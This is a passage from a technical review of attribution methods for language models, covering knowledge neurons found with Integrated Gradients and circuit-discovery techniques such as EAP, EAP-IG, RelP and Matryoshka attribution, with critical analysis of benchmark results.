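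The restriction to the mask position matters more, because a search there can find only neurons that act where the model is already preparing its output. It can't find the early feed-forward neurons that, according to Geva and colleagues, supply the country at the "Tokyo" position. This restriction may be why most of BERT's knowledge neurons were in the top layers.

Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, found evidence that earlier neurons matter too. They tested GPT2-large and Llama-7B on questions whose answers were languages, capitals, countries, colours, numbers or months. They first identified "value neurons", which directly raise the answer's probability, and then "query neurons", whose output helps to activate the value neurons. Zeroing 1,000 query neurons from the shallower layers, at any position, lowered the answer's probability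 by about 95% in both models, compared with 1.1% for 1,000 random neurons. Few of these query neurons had an output with a recognisable connection to the answer. A fact may therefore depend on many neurons that a search at the output position misses.

### Do the neurons belong to a fact?

The filter removes neurons that respond to one phrasing, but it can't remove neurons that promote the word "Dublin", capital cities or nouns in general, because all paraphrases of a question have the same answer. To distinguish neurons specific to the fact from those that promote the word, one would need prompts about other facts with the same answer, such as "James Joyce was born in ___".

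Some neurons seem to promote a type of answer. In BERT, two facts with the same relation shared an average of 1.23 of their roughly four neurons. Yu and Ananiadou describe a neuron in GPT2-large whose output favours country names such as Chile, Nicaragua, Finland and Ireland. Such a neuron would help the model recall thousands of facts without storing any of them.

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the whole procedure to grammar. Their prompts had a blank before a noun, where the right word was "this", "that", "these" or "those". For each pairing of one of these words with a noun, they searched over 1,000 different sentences, so the filter had plenty of variation to work with. It still found two neurons in BERT that track grammatical number:

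- The singular neuron passed the filter for 93% of the pairs with "this" and 75% of those with "that".
- The plural neuron passed for all the pairs with "these" or "those".
- Neither passed for pairs of the opposite number.

Setting the plural neuron to zero also made "two", "both" and "several" less likely before plural nouns, although the search had not used these words. So the neuron's role extends well beyond the prompts that identified it. This is a success by Dai and colleagues' standards, but the procedure found a rule of grammar rather than a fact.

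Niu and colleagues go further and argue that such neurons hold "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge. Part of their evidence is that suppressing the plural neuron also made "scattered" less likely. The word can precede a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", but usually precedes a plural one. The neuron therefore seems to reflect how often words occur together rather than the grammatical rule. This is good evidence that the neuron doesn't encode a clean grammatical category, but weaker evidence that such neurons don't hold knowledge, because a model could store facts in an equally statistical form.

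They also found that neurons for grammar and for facts occupy the same top layers, and suggest that one mechanism handles both. But they searched only at the position of the answer, where neurons that promote any kind of word may well be in the top layers, so the shared location could be a result of how they searched.

In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) reports much less specific neurons in GPT-2 Small. He used IG to rank the neurons of the last FF layer on 20 factual prompts, then compared each prompt's top 20 with 27 neurons he had already linked to general functions, such as favouring common words or marking the ends of clauses. On average, 7.3 of the top 20 were among these 27, compared with 0.18 expected by chance. Eight of the neurons appeared in the top 20 for at least 16 of the 20 prompts, even though the answers ranged from "Paris" to "Jupiter".

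In BERT, facts with different relations shared almost no neurons. The apparent contradiction between the two results may come from how the neurons were selected. Dai and colleagues kept about four neurons per fact from all layers, after filtering over paraphrases. Balogh took a fixed 20 from the last layer and describes no such filter. General-purpose neurons could easily fill the lower places in a list of 20.

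Balogh's other finding is harder to fit with the original claim. Zeroing the top 20 neurons raised the probability of the right answer by 8.0 percentage points on average, and it rose on 17 of the 20 prompts. He concludes that the neurons adjust a prediction that attention has already assembled, and that using IG to locate facts mistakes influence for storage. The distinction is a good one, but the experiment may not test the original method. Removing neurons with high positive scores should usually lower the answer's probability. A consistent rise suggests that the ranking used absolute values and so included neurons with negative scores, which Dai and colleagues would have discarded. Even if the result holds, it concerns one layer of a small model, and Balogh leaves open whether it applies to BERT.

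### Does changing the neurons change the fact?

The neurons chosen by activation are a strong control for the suppression results in BERT. Their average activation on the relevant texts was 2.47, against 0.485 for the neurons chosen by Integrated Gradients, so setting them to zero was a larger change. Yet this barely changed the answer's probability, which suppressing the Integrated Gradients neurons reduced by 29%. That drop is therefore not a general effect of zeroing a few active neurons.

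The editing results are weaker evidence. BERT also uses its word embeddings to compute the output scores, so writing eight copies of the new answer's embedding into a neuron's row pushes the prediction towards that answer whenever the neuron is active. The edit would work even if the neuron had never stored the old answer. Editing random neurons may fail because many of them are close to zero on the prompt, so changing their rows has little effect. A fairer comparison would use random neurons that are as active at the mask as the neurons chosen for editing.

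Niu and colleagues point out that suppressing neurons rarely changes the model's choice. After they zeroed the grammar neurons, BERT still chose the correct form almost as often as before. The largest fall in accuracy was from 100% to 94.8%. They also cite a 2023 evaluation by Yao and colleagues, in which the knowledge-neuron edit produced the desired answer in 1.66% to 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. Niu and colleagues conclude from this evidence that the rest of the model determines the final choice.

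Dai and colleagues could reply that they changed only about four neurons, and they expect that changing more would raise the success rate. Later results for larger sets support this. When Yu and Ananiadou zeroed 200 attention neurons (coordinates inside attention heads) and 100 FF neurons per sentence, the answer's probability fell by more than 99% in both models. Zeroing the same number of random neurons lowered it by 0.14%. But the claim that an answer depends on a set of 300 neurons is much weaker than the claim that four neurons store a fact.

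Niu and colleagues also tested whether filling in a blank is enough to show that a model has a fact. They used ROME, a method by Meng and colleagues (2022) that rewrites one FF matrix. After one edit, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but it still wrote that Ottawa is the capital of Canada. After another, people with a toothache were told to see a lawyer, but people with "tooth pain" were still told to see a dentist. In both cases, the edit changed the answer to a particular wording and little else.

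This counts strongly against treating a successful edit as a change of belief. It is weaker evidence about the neurons that IG finds, because ROME doesn't use them. The unedited model might also store "Canada's capital is Ottawa" and "Ottawa is the capital of Canada" in separate places, so that editing exactly the right neurons for one would leave the other unchanged. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only single-word blanks and that models can express knowledge less directly.

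### Does finding a fact tell us where to edit it?

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested an assumption behind much of this work, that the best place to edit a fact is the place that stores it. They used 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly and located each one by causal tracing:

1. Add noise to the embeddings of the subject, such as "Paris", so that the model no longer gives the right answer.
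2. Restore the original FF outputs at one position in five neighbouring layers.
3. Measure how much of the answer's probability returns.

They then used ROME to write a false answer into one layer at a time, and found that the edit worked no better in layers where tracing had located the fact. The correlation between the tracing result and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, and near zero in most layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

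ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer except the last, which leaves little variation to explain within a layer. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and goals, including erasing and strengthening facts, where success varied more. But tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact but only some happen to, so an edit to another layer can override what the model has stored.

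The near-zero correlation does not directly apply to knowledge neurons, because Hase and colleagues used causal tracing on whole layers rather than IG on single neurons. Their conclusion held in a robustness check that located facts by zeroing representations, which is closer to what Dai and colleagues measure, but this check also worked on whole layers. IG scores for single neurons might predict editing success better, or just as badly.

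The objection to using edits as proof does carry over. Hase and colleagues name the knowledge-neuron experiments among those that check a location by intervening there. Such a check doesn't show that the location is necessary, that it is the best one, or that higher scores mean more successful edits. One could test the last point for IG by applying the same edit to neurons with similar activations but high, middling and low scores, and checking whether success rises with the score for individual facts.

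This objection applies less to the suppression experiment, which adds nothing new to the model. If the answer becomes less likely when a neuron is set to zero, the neuron was contributing to that answer on that prompt. The experiment doesn't show whether the neuron contributed the fact or a general preference for cities.

### A different baseline for each word

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, changed the baseline and extended the search to two multilingual models, m-BERT and mGPT. Instead of zero, their baseline is the neuron's activation after they replace one word of the prompt with a neutral token, the mask in m-BERT and the end-of-text marker in mGPT. They repeat this for every word, add up the scores and normalise them. (Their definition multiplies the average gradient by the neuron's change from the baseline, but the approximation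 they print multiplies it by the full activation. If the code does the same, the scores lose completeness.)

To compare the method with the original one, they suppressed and amplified the neurons that each method found. They divided the change in the target fact's probability by the change for a randomly chosen fact of a different type, and added the two ratios together:

| Prompts and model | Zero baseline (Dai and colleagues) | Word-by-word baseline |
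|---|---|---|
| English, m-BERT | 3.944 | 4.035 |
| English, mGPT | 5.207 | 5.603 |
| Chinese, m-BERT | 5.579 | 10.285 |
| Chinese, mGPT | 5.439 | 7.859 |

The new baseline helps a lot in Chinese but hardly at all in English. Both methods look less precise than "localise" suggests. A total of 4 means an average ratio of 2, so changing the neurons for an English fact in m-BERT affected an unrelated fact about half as much as the target fact. Chen and colleagues report no results for randomly chosen neurons, which would show how much of the effect on the target fact is specific to the selected neurons.

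Chen and colleagues call neurons "language-independent" if the search finds them for the same fact in both English and Chinese. In Chinese, editing these neurons worked better than editing the English and Chinese neurons one after the other (7.175 against 4.092 in m-BERT). In English it worked worse (2.359 against 3.800), and they don't discuss this reversal.

They also found pairs of neurons that seem to back each other up. Suppressing either member of such a "degenerate" pair hardly affects the answer, but suppressing both lowers its probability a lot. These pairs show why zeroing units one at a time can miss contributors. They searched only for pairs, because testing every subset would be too slow, so larger backup groups may exist. They also didn't test random pairs, so we don't know how many unrelated neurons would qualify.

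Chen and colleagues then used these neurons to detect false statements, classifying a statement as true if the neurons' average activation exceeded a threshold. On English facts in m-BERT, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.362 to 0.541. The gains in mGPT were much larger but mean little, because mGPT labelled nearly every statement as true when asked directly, so the baseline's precision was only 0.010.

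### A score without gradients

Yu and Ananiadou wanted a score cheap enough for every neuron in a large model. For an FF neuron with activation $m$ and output row $v$, they compute

$$\log p(w \mid r + mv) - \log p(w \mid r),$$

where $w$ is the answer, $r$ is the residual stream just before the FF layer adds its output, and the unembedding turns each vector directly into a probability. This needs one forward pass and no gradients. Like IG-Lens, it ignores what later layers do with the neuron's output, which is why they need a separate score for query neurons.

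They tested it by zeroing the ten FF neurons with the highest scores for each sentence. The table gives the average probability of the right answer, in per cent, for some of the scores they compared:

| Neurons zeroed | GPT2-large | Llama-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1 | 21.5 |
| Top 10 by increase in log probability | 3.4 | 9.2 |
| Top 10 by increase in probability | 3.7 | 10.0 |
| Top 10 by activation and the answer's rank in the neuron's output | 4.0 | 13.0 |
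| Top 10 by size of activation | 8.6 | 22.9 |

Yu and Ananiadou don't include IG among the seven scores they compare with their own, and they leave a comparison with gradient methods to future work. Their results therefore don't show whether their score finds better neurons than IG or only finds them faster.

Activation is a poor score here as well, and zeroing the most active neurons even made the right answer slightly more likely. The other scores in the table, which all take the answer into account, do much better. The original BERT comparison, in which IG beat activation, is therefore only weak evidence for IG. A stronger test would compare IG with a simple score such as the neuron's activation times the answer's rank-based weight in the neuron's output.

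### Neurons for grammar, truth and bias

More recent papers use IG to look for neurons behind whole behaviours:

- *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) scores the gated FF neurons of Llama 3 and groups them by the part of speech of the word the model predicts.
- *Truth Neurons* (2025) scores units in both FF layers and attention modules, to find those that help a model to tell true statements from false ones.
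- *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* (2026) looks for neurons that help with a task and neurons that hinder it. Its target is the sum of the log probabilities of all the tokens in the answer, so it isn't limited to one-word answers as the BERT experiments were.
- *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026) uses the method of Dai and colleagues to find neurons that carry knowledge about social bias, and then strengthens them to make the model less biased.

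*The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) argues that learned features are better units of analysis than neurons. It compares the features with neurons identified by the method of Chen and colleagues, which it judges the most precise at finding knowledge neurons.

Behaviours are harder to isolate than facts because the prompts for a behaviour can share many other features. If the true answers in a dataset tend to be longer or more cautious than the false ones, a neuron that promotes cautious wording will score highly for truthfulness. Grouping neurons by the predicted part of speech has the same weakness as the search for grammatical number. A neuron that promotes common nouns will score highly whenever the next word is a noun, even if it plays no part in analysing the sentence.

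Such claims need to be checked against an equal number of random neurons, but this control is easy to pass. When Yu and Ananiadou zeroed hundreds of random neurons, it had almost no effect, so nearly any set that affects the output would look special by comparison. A more informative control matches the random neurons by layer and activation, or uses neurons that the same method finds for a different behaviour. Yu and Ananiadou made a similar comparison for attention heads. Removing the top 1% of heads for one type of answer lowered the probability of such answers by about half, and that of semantically unrelated answers by about 9%.

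Effects on unrelated text need a separate test. Dai and colleagues measured damage only on other fill-in-the-blank facts, so they would not have detected a loss of fluency or grammar elsewhere. Balogh found that zeroing 20 general-purpose neurons in GPT-2 Small raised perplexity on Wikipedia text by 2.1%. Zeroing the 20 neurons that IG ranked highest, many of them from the same general-purpose set, made factual answers more likely. A test on factual prompts alone would therefore have made removing such neurons look like an improvement.

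## Finding circuits with Integrated Gradients

A list of important neurons doesn't show how they work together. A circuit adds the connections between them. Most circuit searches that use attribution follow the same steps:

1. Divide the model into nodes, such as heads and FF layers, or into the edges that connect them.
2. Score every node or edge on many pairs of actual and counterfactual prompts, and average the scores.
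3. Keep the units with the highest scores.
4. Ablate everything else and measure how much of the behaviour remains.

IG can supply the scores. They only need to rank the units usefully, because the final ablation tests the result directly. But Franco and colleagues found separate circuits for different name orders, which suggests that averaging over prompts can merge several circuits into one.

### From activation patching to edge attribution patching

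Each node in a transformer takes as input the sum of the outputs of all earlier nodes. The edge from node $u$ to node $v$ is the part of $v$'s input that comes from $u$. Patching this edge changes what $v$ receives from $u$, while all other nodes still receive $u$'s original output. For example, to test whether an upper head uses the output of an early FF layer, a researcher could run the model on the Tokyo prompt but give only that head the FF layer's output from the Paris prompt.

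GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges by the count of Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*. Patching each of them on 1,000 prompt pairs would take more than 32 million forward passes. Attribution patching avoids this by using a Taylor expansion. Let $e$ be an edge's activation on the actual prompt, $e'$ its activation on the counterfactual prompt, and $F$ the target. Then

$$F(e') = F(e) + (e' - e)^\top \frac{\partial F}{\partial e} + \text{higher-order terms}.$$

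Activation patching measures $F(e') - F(e)$, and attribution patching keeps only the first-order term.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, apply this estimate to every edge and call the method edge attribution patching (EAP). Because $v$'s input is a sum, the target has the same slope with respect to every edge that enters $v$. If $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the actual and counterfactual prompts, the score is

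$$\mathrm{EAP}(u, v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \nabla_v F,$$

where $\nabla_v F$ is the gradient with respect to $v$'s input on the actual prompt. As with other uses of attribution patching, this takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

Syed and colleagues compared the resulting circuits with ones that researchers had found by hand for three tasks: naming the recipient of an object, choosing a later year, and completing the documentation of a Python function. On two of the tasks, EAP recovered the known circuit better than ACDC, an automatic search that patches edges one at a time.

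This success can't be due to accurate estimates. On the documentation task, the EAP scores were only weakly related to the measured effects of patching ($R^2 = 0.27$). Syed and colleagues fitted a line with a slope of 0.53 and concluded that EAP makes effects look about twice as large as they are. The slope alone doesn't support this, because an $R^2$ of 0.27 means a correlation of about 0.52, and two equally spread sets of numbers with that correlation would give about the same slope even if neither was larger on average.

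Their other evidence is better. For some edges with very high scores, they moved the activation gradually to its counterfactual value. The target followed a concave curve, so the slope at the start overestimated the total change. Running ACDC on the edges that EAP kept also gave better results than EAP alone.

### Averaging between the two prompts

EAP can also miss an important edge altogether. In this invented example, an edge carries a number $z$ that determines how much a later head attends to "Tokyo". The attention weight is $1/(1 + e^{-z})$, and the logit difference between "Japan" and "France" is ten times this weight. On the actual prompt $z$ is 6 and the weight is 0.998. On the counterfactual prompt $z$ is 0 and the weight is 0.5. The curve is almost flat at 6, so EAP gives the edge a score near zero:

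| Method | Change in the logit difference |
|---|---|
| EAP, with the slope at $z = 6$ | −0.15 |
| Average of 5 slopes between 0 and 6 | −3.49 |
| Average of 20 slopes between 0 and 6 | −4.60 |
| Patching the edge | −4.98 |

Hanna and colleagues therefore combine EAP with IG. Their method, EAP-IG, moves the token embeddings from those of the counterfactual prompt, $x'$, to those of the actual prompt, $x$, and averages the gradients along the way:

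$$\mathrm{EAP\text{-}IG}(u, v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^m \nabla_v F\!\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\right).$$

EAP-IG applies the hybrid variant of IG to edges. Hanna and colleagues use five steps, so EAP-IG needs about five times as many gradient computations as EAP.

EAP-IG also works with targets that EAP can't use, such as the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output distribution has moved from the original one. This target suits any task because it doesn't require choosing a right and a wrong answer. On the unaltered prompt, the divergence is at its minimum of 0, so its gradient is zero and EAP scores every edge 0. EAP-IG avoids this problem by using blended inputs, where the gradient is nonzero.

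Adding steps brings the score closer to the effect of the patch in the attention weight example, but not in general, because EAP-IG changes the whole input while a patch changes only one edge. In the earlier network $h_1h_2$, for example, patching either unit changes the output by 1, but the hybrid gives the units scores of 1/4 and 1/2, and adding steps won't remove the difference. EAP-IG is therefore a different way of ranking edges, and only sometimes a more accurate estimate of patching.

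*Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) uses EAP-IG to find circuits for editing a model's knowledge. It chooses EAP-IG as a compromise between accuracy and computation, arguing that plain EAP often misses important intermediate nodes.

### Circuit faithfulness and circuit completeness

Two measures are common for testing a circuit. Let $m(C)$ be the average target when everything outside the circuit $C$ is ablated. Write $M$ for the whole model, $\varnothing$ for the model with every unit ablated, and $\bar C$ for everything outside the circuit. Then

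$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{circuit completeness}(C) = \frac{m(\bar C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a circuit completeness of 0, so lower circuit completeness is better, despite the name. Suppose the logit difference is 5 in the whole model and −5 with everything ablated. If the circuit alone gives 4 and the rest of the model alone gives −3, faithfulness is 0.9 and circuit completeness is 0.2.

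The two measures can disagree when a model has backup components. If either of two heads can carry the city's identity to the last position, a circuit with only one of them can be perfectly faithful. But the rest of the model still works through the other head, so circuit completeness is close to 1.

The results also depend on the ablation method. Hanna and colleagues replace the activations outside the circuit with those from the counterfactual prompt, while other researchers use means or zeros. As with single patches, counterfactual ablation has no effect on units that behave the same on both prompts, so a faithful circuit may omit them.

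### Why overlap with a known circuit is a poor guide

Hanna and colleagues tested EAP and EAP-IG on GPT-2 small with six tasks:

| Task | Actual prompt | Change in the counterfactual prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | John gives Mary a bottle of milk | A third name replaces John's second mention |
| Gender bias | "The nurse said that" | "man" replaces "nurse" |
| Later year | "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" | The first year ends in 01 |
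| Capital and country | "Tirana, the capital of" | Another capital, such as Brasilia |
| Verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | "key" replaces "keys" |
| Category | "diamonds, and other" | An item from another category, such as cars |

The datasets had between 190 and 2,000 examples. For each task, Hanna and colleagues built circuits of 30 to 1,000 edges, and up to 2,000 if none of the smaller ones was faithful. They aimed to recover at least 85% of the model's performance with 1% to 2% of its edges. They chose edges with a greedy search, which gave more faithful circuits than taking the edges with the highest scores, and then removed nodes that had lost all their inputs or outputs.

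EAP-IG circuits were at least as faithful as EAP circuits, and more faithful on many tasks. On some tasks, circuits based on actual patching effects were better than both. Both EAP and EAP-IG circuits shared most of their nodes with known circuits, so comparing nodes would have missed much of the difference between the methods.

For example, if a model passes information along a chain of ten edges, a search that finds nine of them has 90% overlap with the right circuit but may recover none of the behaviour. Two circuits can also contain the same nodes but connect them differently. Conversely, a search might find a different backup head from the one in the reference circuit, and get a faithful circuit with less overlap. The high scores that Syed and colleagues report for EAP measure agreement with earlier circuits, so they are weaker evidence than they seem. Syed and colleagues also warn that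 circuits found by hand are imperfect.

### Circuits of learned features

A head or an FF layer may do several jobs at once, so a circuit of heads and layers can be faithful and still hard to interpret. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, use smaller units. They train sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation vector $a$ as a sum of learned directions:

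$$a \approx b + \sum_k f_k\, d_k.$$

Each $d_k$ is a fixed direction, $b$ is a constant vector, and $f_k$ is the strength of feature $k$ on the current input. Training keeps most strengths at zero, with the aim of giving each feature one recognisable meaning, such as plural nouns.

Marks and colleagues score the features using IG over activations, with the feature strengths as the variables and a counterfactual prompt as the baseline. The sum of features never reproduces the activation exactly, so the remaining error can also be a unit in the circuit. A large score for the error means the features leave out something the model uses. Hanna and colleagues found that, on their tasks, a method of this kind performed about as well as EAP-IG but took longer.

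Marks and colleagues use the circuits to improve classifiers with a procedure called SHIFT, in which a person inspects the features in a classifier's circuit and ablates those that should not matter for the task. For example, a classifier meant to recognise professions might use features for gender. Marks and colleagues report that ablating irrelevant features makes classifiers generalise better. They also built an automatic pipeline that found thousands of feature circuits for behaviours that no researcher had chosen in advance.

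The improvement from SHIFT is good evidence that the features matter to the classifier and that people can often recognise the ones irrelevant to the task. It is weaker evidence that the whole circuit is right, since SHIFT can work even if the circuit leaves out many features or connects them wrongly.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

These experiments used different tasks and measures, which makes their results hard to compare. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a shared test, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, with a leaderboard and a private test set. The circuit part uses GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The tasks are naming the recipient, addition and subtraction, a simple multiple-choice task, and science questions from the easy and challenge parts of the ARC dataset. The smaller models are not tested on tasks that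 are too hard for them, which leaves twelve combinations of task and model.

The benchmark tests circuits of many sizes. If $C_p$ contains the top proportion $p$ of a model's units, the two scores are

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 \text{faithfulness}(C_p)\,dp, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 \big|1 - \text{faithfulness}(C_p)\big|\,dp.$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher for circuits that favour the right answer more strongly, while the circuit-model distance (CMD) is lower for circuits that match the model more closely. A circuit that favours the right answer twice as strongly as the model does has a faithfulness of 2, which improves its CPR but worsens its CMD.

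Arora and colleagues list these CMD scores for Llama 3.1:

| Method | Recipient | Arithmetic | Multiple choice | ARC easy | ARC challenge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG (hybrid) | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| EAP-IG (over activations) | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Attribution patching on nodes | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
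| IG on nodes | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| Random scores | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Scoring edges rather than nodes matters much more here than averaging gradients. For edges, neither version of IG improves on plain EAP overall, and IG over activations does clearly worse on the science questions. For nodes, IG helps on the recipient task and arithmetic but hardly at all elsewhere. So the advantage Hanna and colleagues found on GPT-2 small doesn't seem to carry over to edges in this larger model, at least as measured by CMD.

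Part of the difficulty may be that scores vary between prompts. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects worked particularly well in a competition based on the benchmark.

### Neurons and RelP

Marks and colleagues used learned features because many researchers believed that neurons were too hard to interpret. Arora and colleagues challenge this belief by testing Llama 3.1 8B on four subject-verb agreement tasks from *Sparse Feature Circuits*. In the simplest, the model continues "The parents" with "are", and the counterfactual prompt is "The parent". The others put a phrase or clause near the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". For each task, they scored the units on 300 pairs of prompts and tested the circuits on 40 others. The target was the logit difference between the two verb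 forms, and they ablated units by setting them to their means.

Arora and colleagues used IG over activations to compare two ways of dividing up an FF layer. Some earlier work had scored the coordinates of the layer's output, after the matrix $W_2$. When they instead scored the neurons just before $W_2$, they got circuits about 100 times smaller for the same faithfulness. They found a similar difference in Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

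They attribute this to the nonlinear function acting on each neuron separately, which makes individual neurons more likely to develop their own roles during training. The same is not true of the output coordinates. A single neuron can change thousands of them, so a circuit made of coordinates needs many to capture the effect of one neuron.

With IG, circuits of learned features were still somewhat smaller than circuits of neurons. RelP, a method that Jafari and colleagues published in 2025, closed the gap. RelP doesn't average gradients along a path. It changes how the gradient passes through the nonlinear parts of the model, according to these rules:

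| Operation | Treatment in the backward pass |
|---|---|
| Normalisation | Hold the number it divides by constant |
| SiLU, $s\,\sigma(s)$ | Hold $\sigma(s)$ constant, where $\sigma(s) = 1/(1 + e^{-s})$ |
| Attention | Hold the attention weights constant |
| Product in a gated FF layer | Halve the gradient |

The forward pass stays the same. The score is the unit's change from its baseline times the gradient these rules give. In the earlier example, EAP missed an edge because the softmax was nearly flat. A flat SiLU can cause a unit to be missed in the same way, and RelP avoids this error by using $\sigma(s)$ as the slope.

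The half rule corrects a double count. With $\sigma(s)$ held constant at $c$, a gated neuron's activation is $h = c\,s\,t$, where $s$ is the gate sum and $t$ is the sum it multiplies. Multiplying each sum by its gradient and adding the results gives

$$s\,(c\,t) + t\,(c\,s) = 2\,c\,s\,t = 2h.$$

Without the rule, the total credit would double at each gated layer on a path, so a path through ten such layers would get 1,024 times the correct amount. Halving the gradient restores the right total. In the earlier example of a gated neuron, where IG gave the two tokens 0.40 and 0.33, RelP gives each about 0.37.

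Arora and colleagues' proof that the scores are complete covers only a baseline of zero. With a counterfactual baseline, the constants still come from the actual prompt, so the scores may not add up to the difference in output between the prompts. For the product $st$, with both factors rising from 0.5 to 1, the scores under the half rule total 0.5, but the product rises by 0.75.

On the agreement tasks, RelP reached nearly perfect faithfulness and circuit completeness with about 200 neurons and one backward pass. IG used ten backward passes and needed more neurons for similar results. RelP also did better than IG when Arora and colleagues used a baseline of zero instead of a counterfactual prompt, which matters for behaviours that have no obvious counterfactual.

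They then scored the edges among the top 1,000 neurons. RelP did better than IG, recovering over 80% of the behaviour with about 100,000 edges. They describe this as 10% of the candidate edges, but they count only up to 500,000 candidates, which would make it at least 20%. The graph is still far too large for a person to read.

For a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, RelP produced a smaller graph of 257 neurons. Arora and colleagues selected 23 whose automatic descriptions seemed meaningful and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made it name the capitals of other states. For most of 50 similar questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.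 These results support the roles assigned to the selected neurons, but the other 234 remain unexplained.

The evidence for RelP's advantage over IG is limited. In their main comparison, Arora and colleagues used IG over activations rather than conductance, and the tasks concern only one grammatical rule. They describe RelP as the best method on the benchmark's edge test, but their table shows it tied with plain EAP at an average CMD of 0.08. Recomputing the averages from the rounded task scores puts EAP slightly ahead, at 0.080 against 0.084 for RelP.

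### Matryoshka attribution

IG, EAP and RelP all score the units first and test the circuit afterwards. *Matryoshka Attribution*, from September 2026, instead trains the scores so that the resulting circuits do well. The name refers to Russian dolls, because each circuit contains all the smaller ones. Every unit starts with a score of zero, and each training step works as follows:

1. Pick a prompt pair and a random number $k$ of units to keep.
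2. Give unit $i$ a weight $\alpha_i = \sigma(s_i + c)$, where $s_i$ is its score and the constant $c$ makes the weights add up to $k$.
3. Run the model with each unit's activation replaced by a mixture, a share $\alpha_i$ of its own activation and a share $1 - \alpha_i$ of its counterfactual one.
4. Change the scores to make the model favour the right answer more strongly.

Because $k$ varies, the scores have to work for both small and large circuits. After training, a researcher ranks the units by score and tests circuits in which each unit is either fully kept or fully replaced.

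The method is closely related to IG. At the first step all scores are equal, so every unit has the same weight $t = k/N$, where $N$ is the number of units. This puts the model at a point on a path between the counterfactual and the actual run. The gradient for a unit's score is its change in activation times the gradient of the target at that point, multiplied by $t(1 - t)$, the slope of $\sigma$. Averaging over all possible $k$ gives an IG score in which the middle of the path counts more than the ends. The method also subtracts the average over all units, which doesn't affect the ranking. This connection to IG assumes plain gradient descent, and later steps differ from IG because the weights are no longer equal.

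On the benchmark's private test set, the edge version of Matryoshka attribution has an average CPR of 5.6, against 1.95 for the next entry. The paper also reports the average CPR for nodes on the public validation set:

| Method | Backward passes per task | CPR |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times change in activation | 100–1,000 | 0.46 |
| IG (hybrid), 5 steps | 500–5,000 | 0.82 |
| Conductance, 5 steps | 500–5,000 | 0.83 |
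| IG (hybrid), 10 steps | 1,000–10,000 | 1.30 |
| IG (hybrid), 30 steps | 3,000–30,000 | 1.29 |
| Expected gradients | 100–1,000 | 1.31 |
| RelP | 100–1,000 | 0.72 |
| AttnLRP | 100–1,000 | 1.32 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 500 | 2.06 |

A random ranking scores about 0.25. Without learning, Matryoshka attribution scores 1.33, about the same as IG with ten steps, so most of its advantage comes from training the scores. For edges, Matryoshka attribution scores 6.59, compared with 1.56 for EAP-IG and 2.53 for Edge Pruning, an older method that also learns which edges to keep.

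A circuit that matched the model at every size would have a CPR of 1, so the high scores for edges need careful interpretation. A score of 6.59 means that the circuits favour the right answer far more strongly than the model does, presumably because they leave out components that work against it. CMD can't be smaller than the distance between CPR and 1, so these circuits would have a CMD of at least about 5.6, which means they reproduce the model's behaviour poorly despite producing the right answer well. To address this problem, Hanna and colleagues ranked edges by absolute score, which keeps components with strong negative effects. Matryoshka attribution could train on a different loss, such as one that penalises any departure from the model's output.

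*Matryoshka Attribution* acknowledges that CPR can reward excessive logit differences and gives large circuits too much weight. It therefore adds a second measure, compactness, which counts how often the circuit scores the right answer above the wrong one and gives small circuits more weight. Like CPR, compactness doesn't penalise circuits for scoring higher than the full model. IG does much better on compactness than on CPR. Matryoshka attribution scores higher than IG or slightly lower, depending on the type of unit. A version trained more on small circuits beats IG on compactness but has a somewhat lower CPR than the standard version.

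RelP scores low in the table, although it works well on neurons. One reason may be that it holds attention weights constant, which leaves out a unit's effect on where a head attends. On the recipient task in GPT-2 small, RelP scored 0.25, no better than chance, and letting gradients pass through the attention weights raised this to 1.41. But the same change lowered the score on Llama from 1.11 to 0.41, so constant attention weights can't be the whole explanation. AttnLRP, a related method with its own rules for attention, does about as well as ten-step IG with a tenth of the passes.

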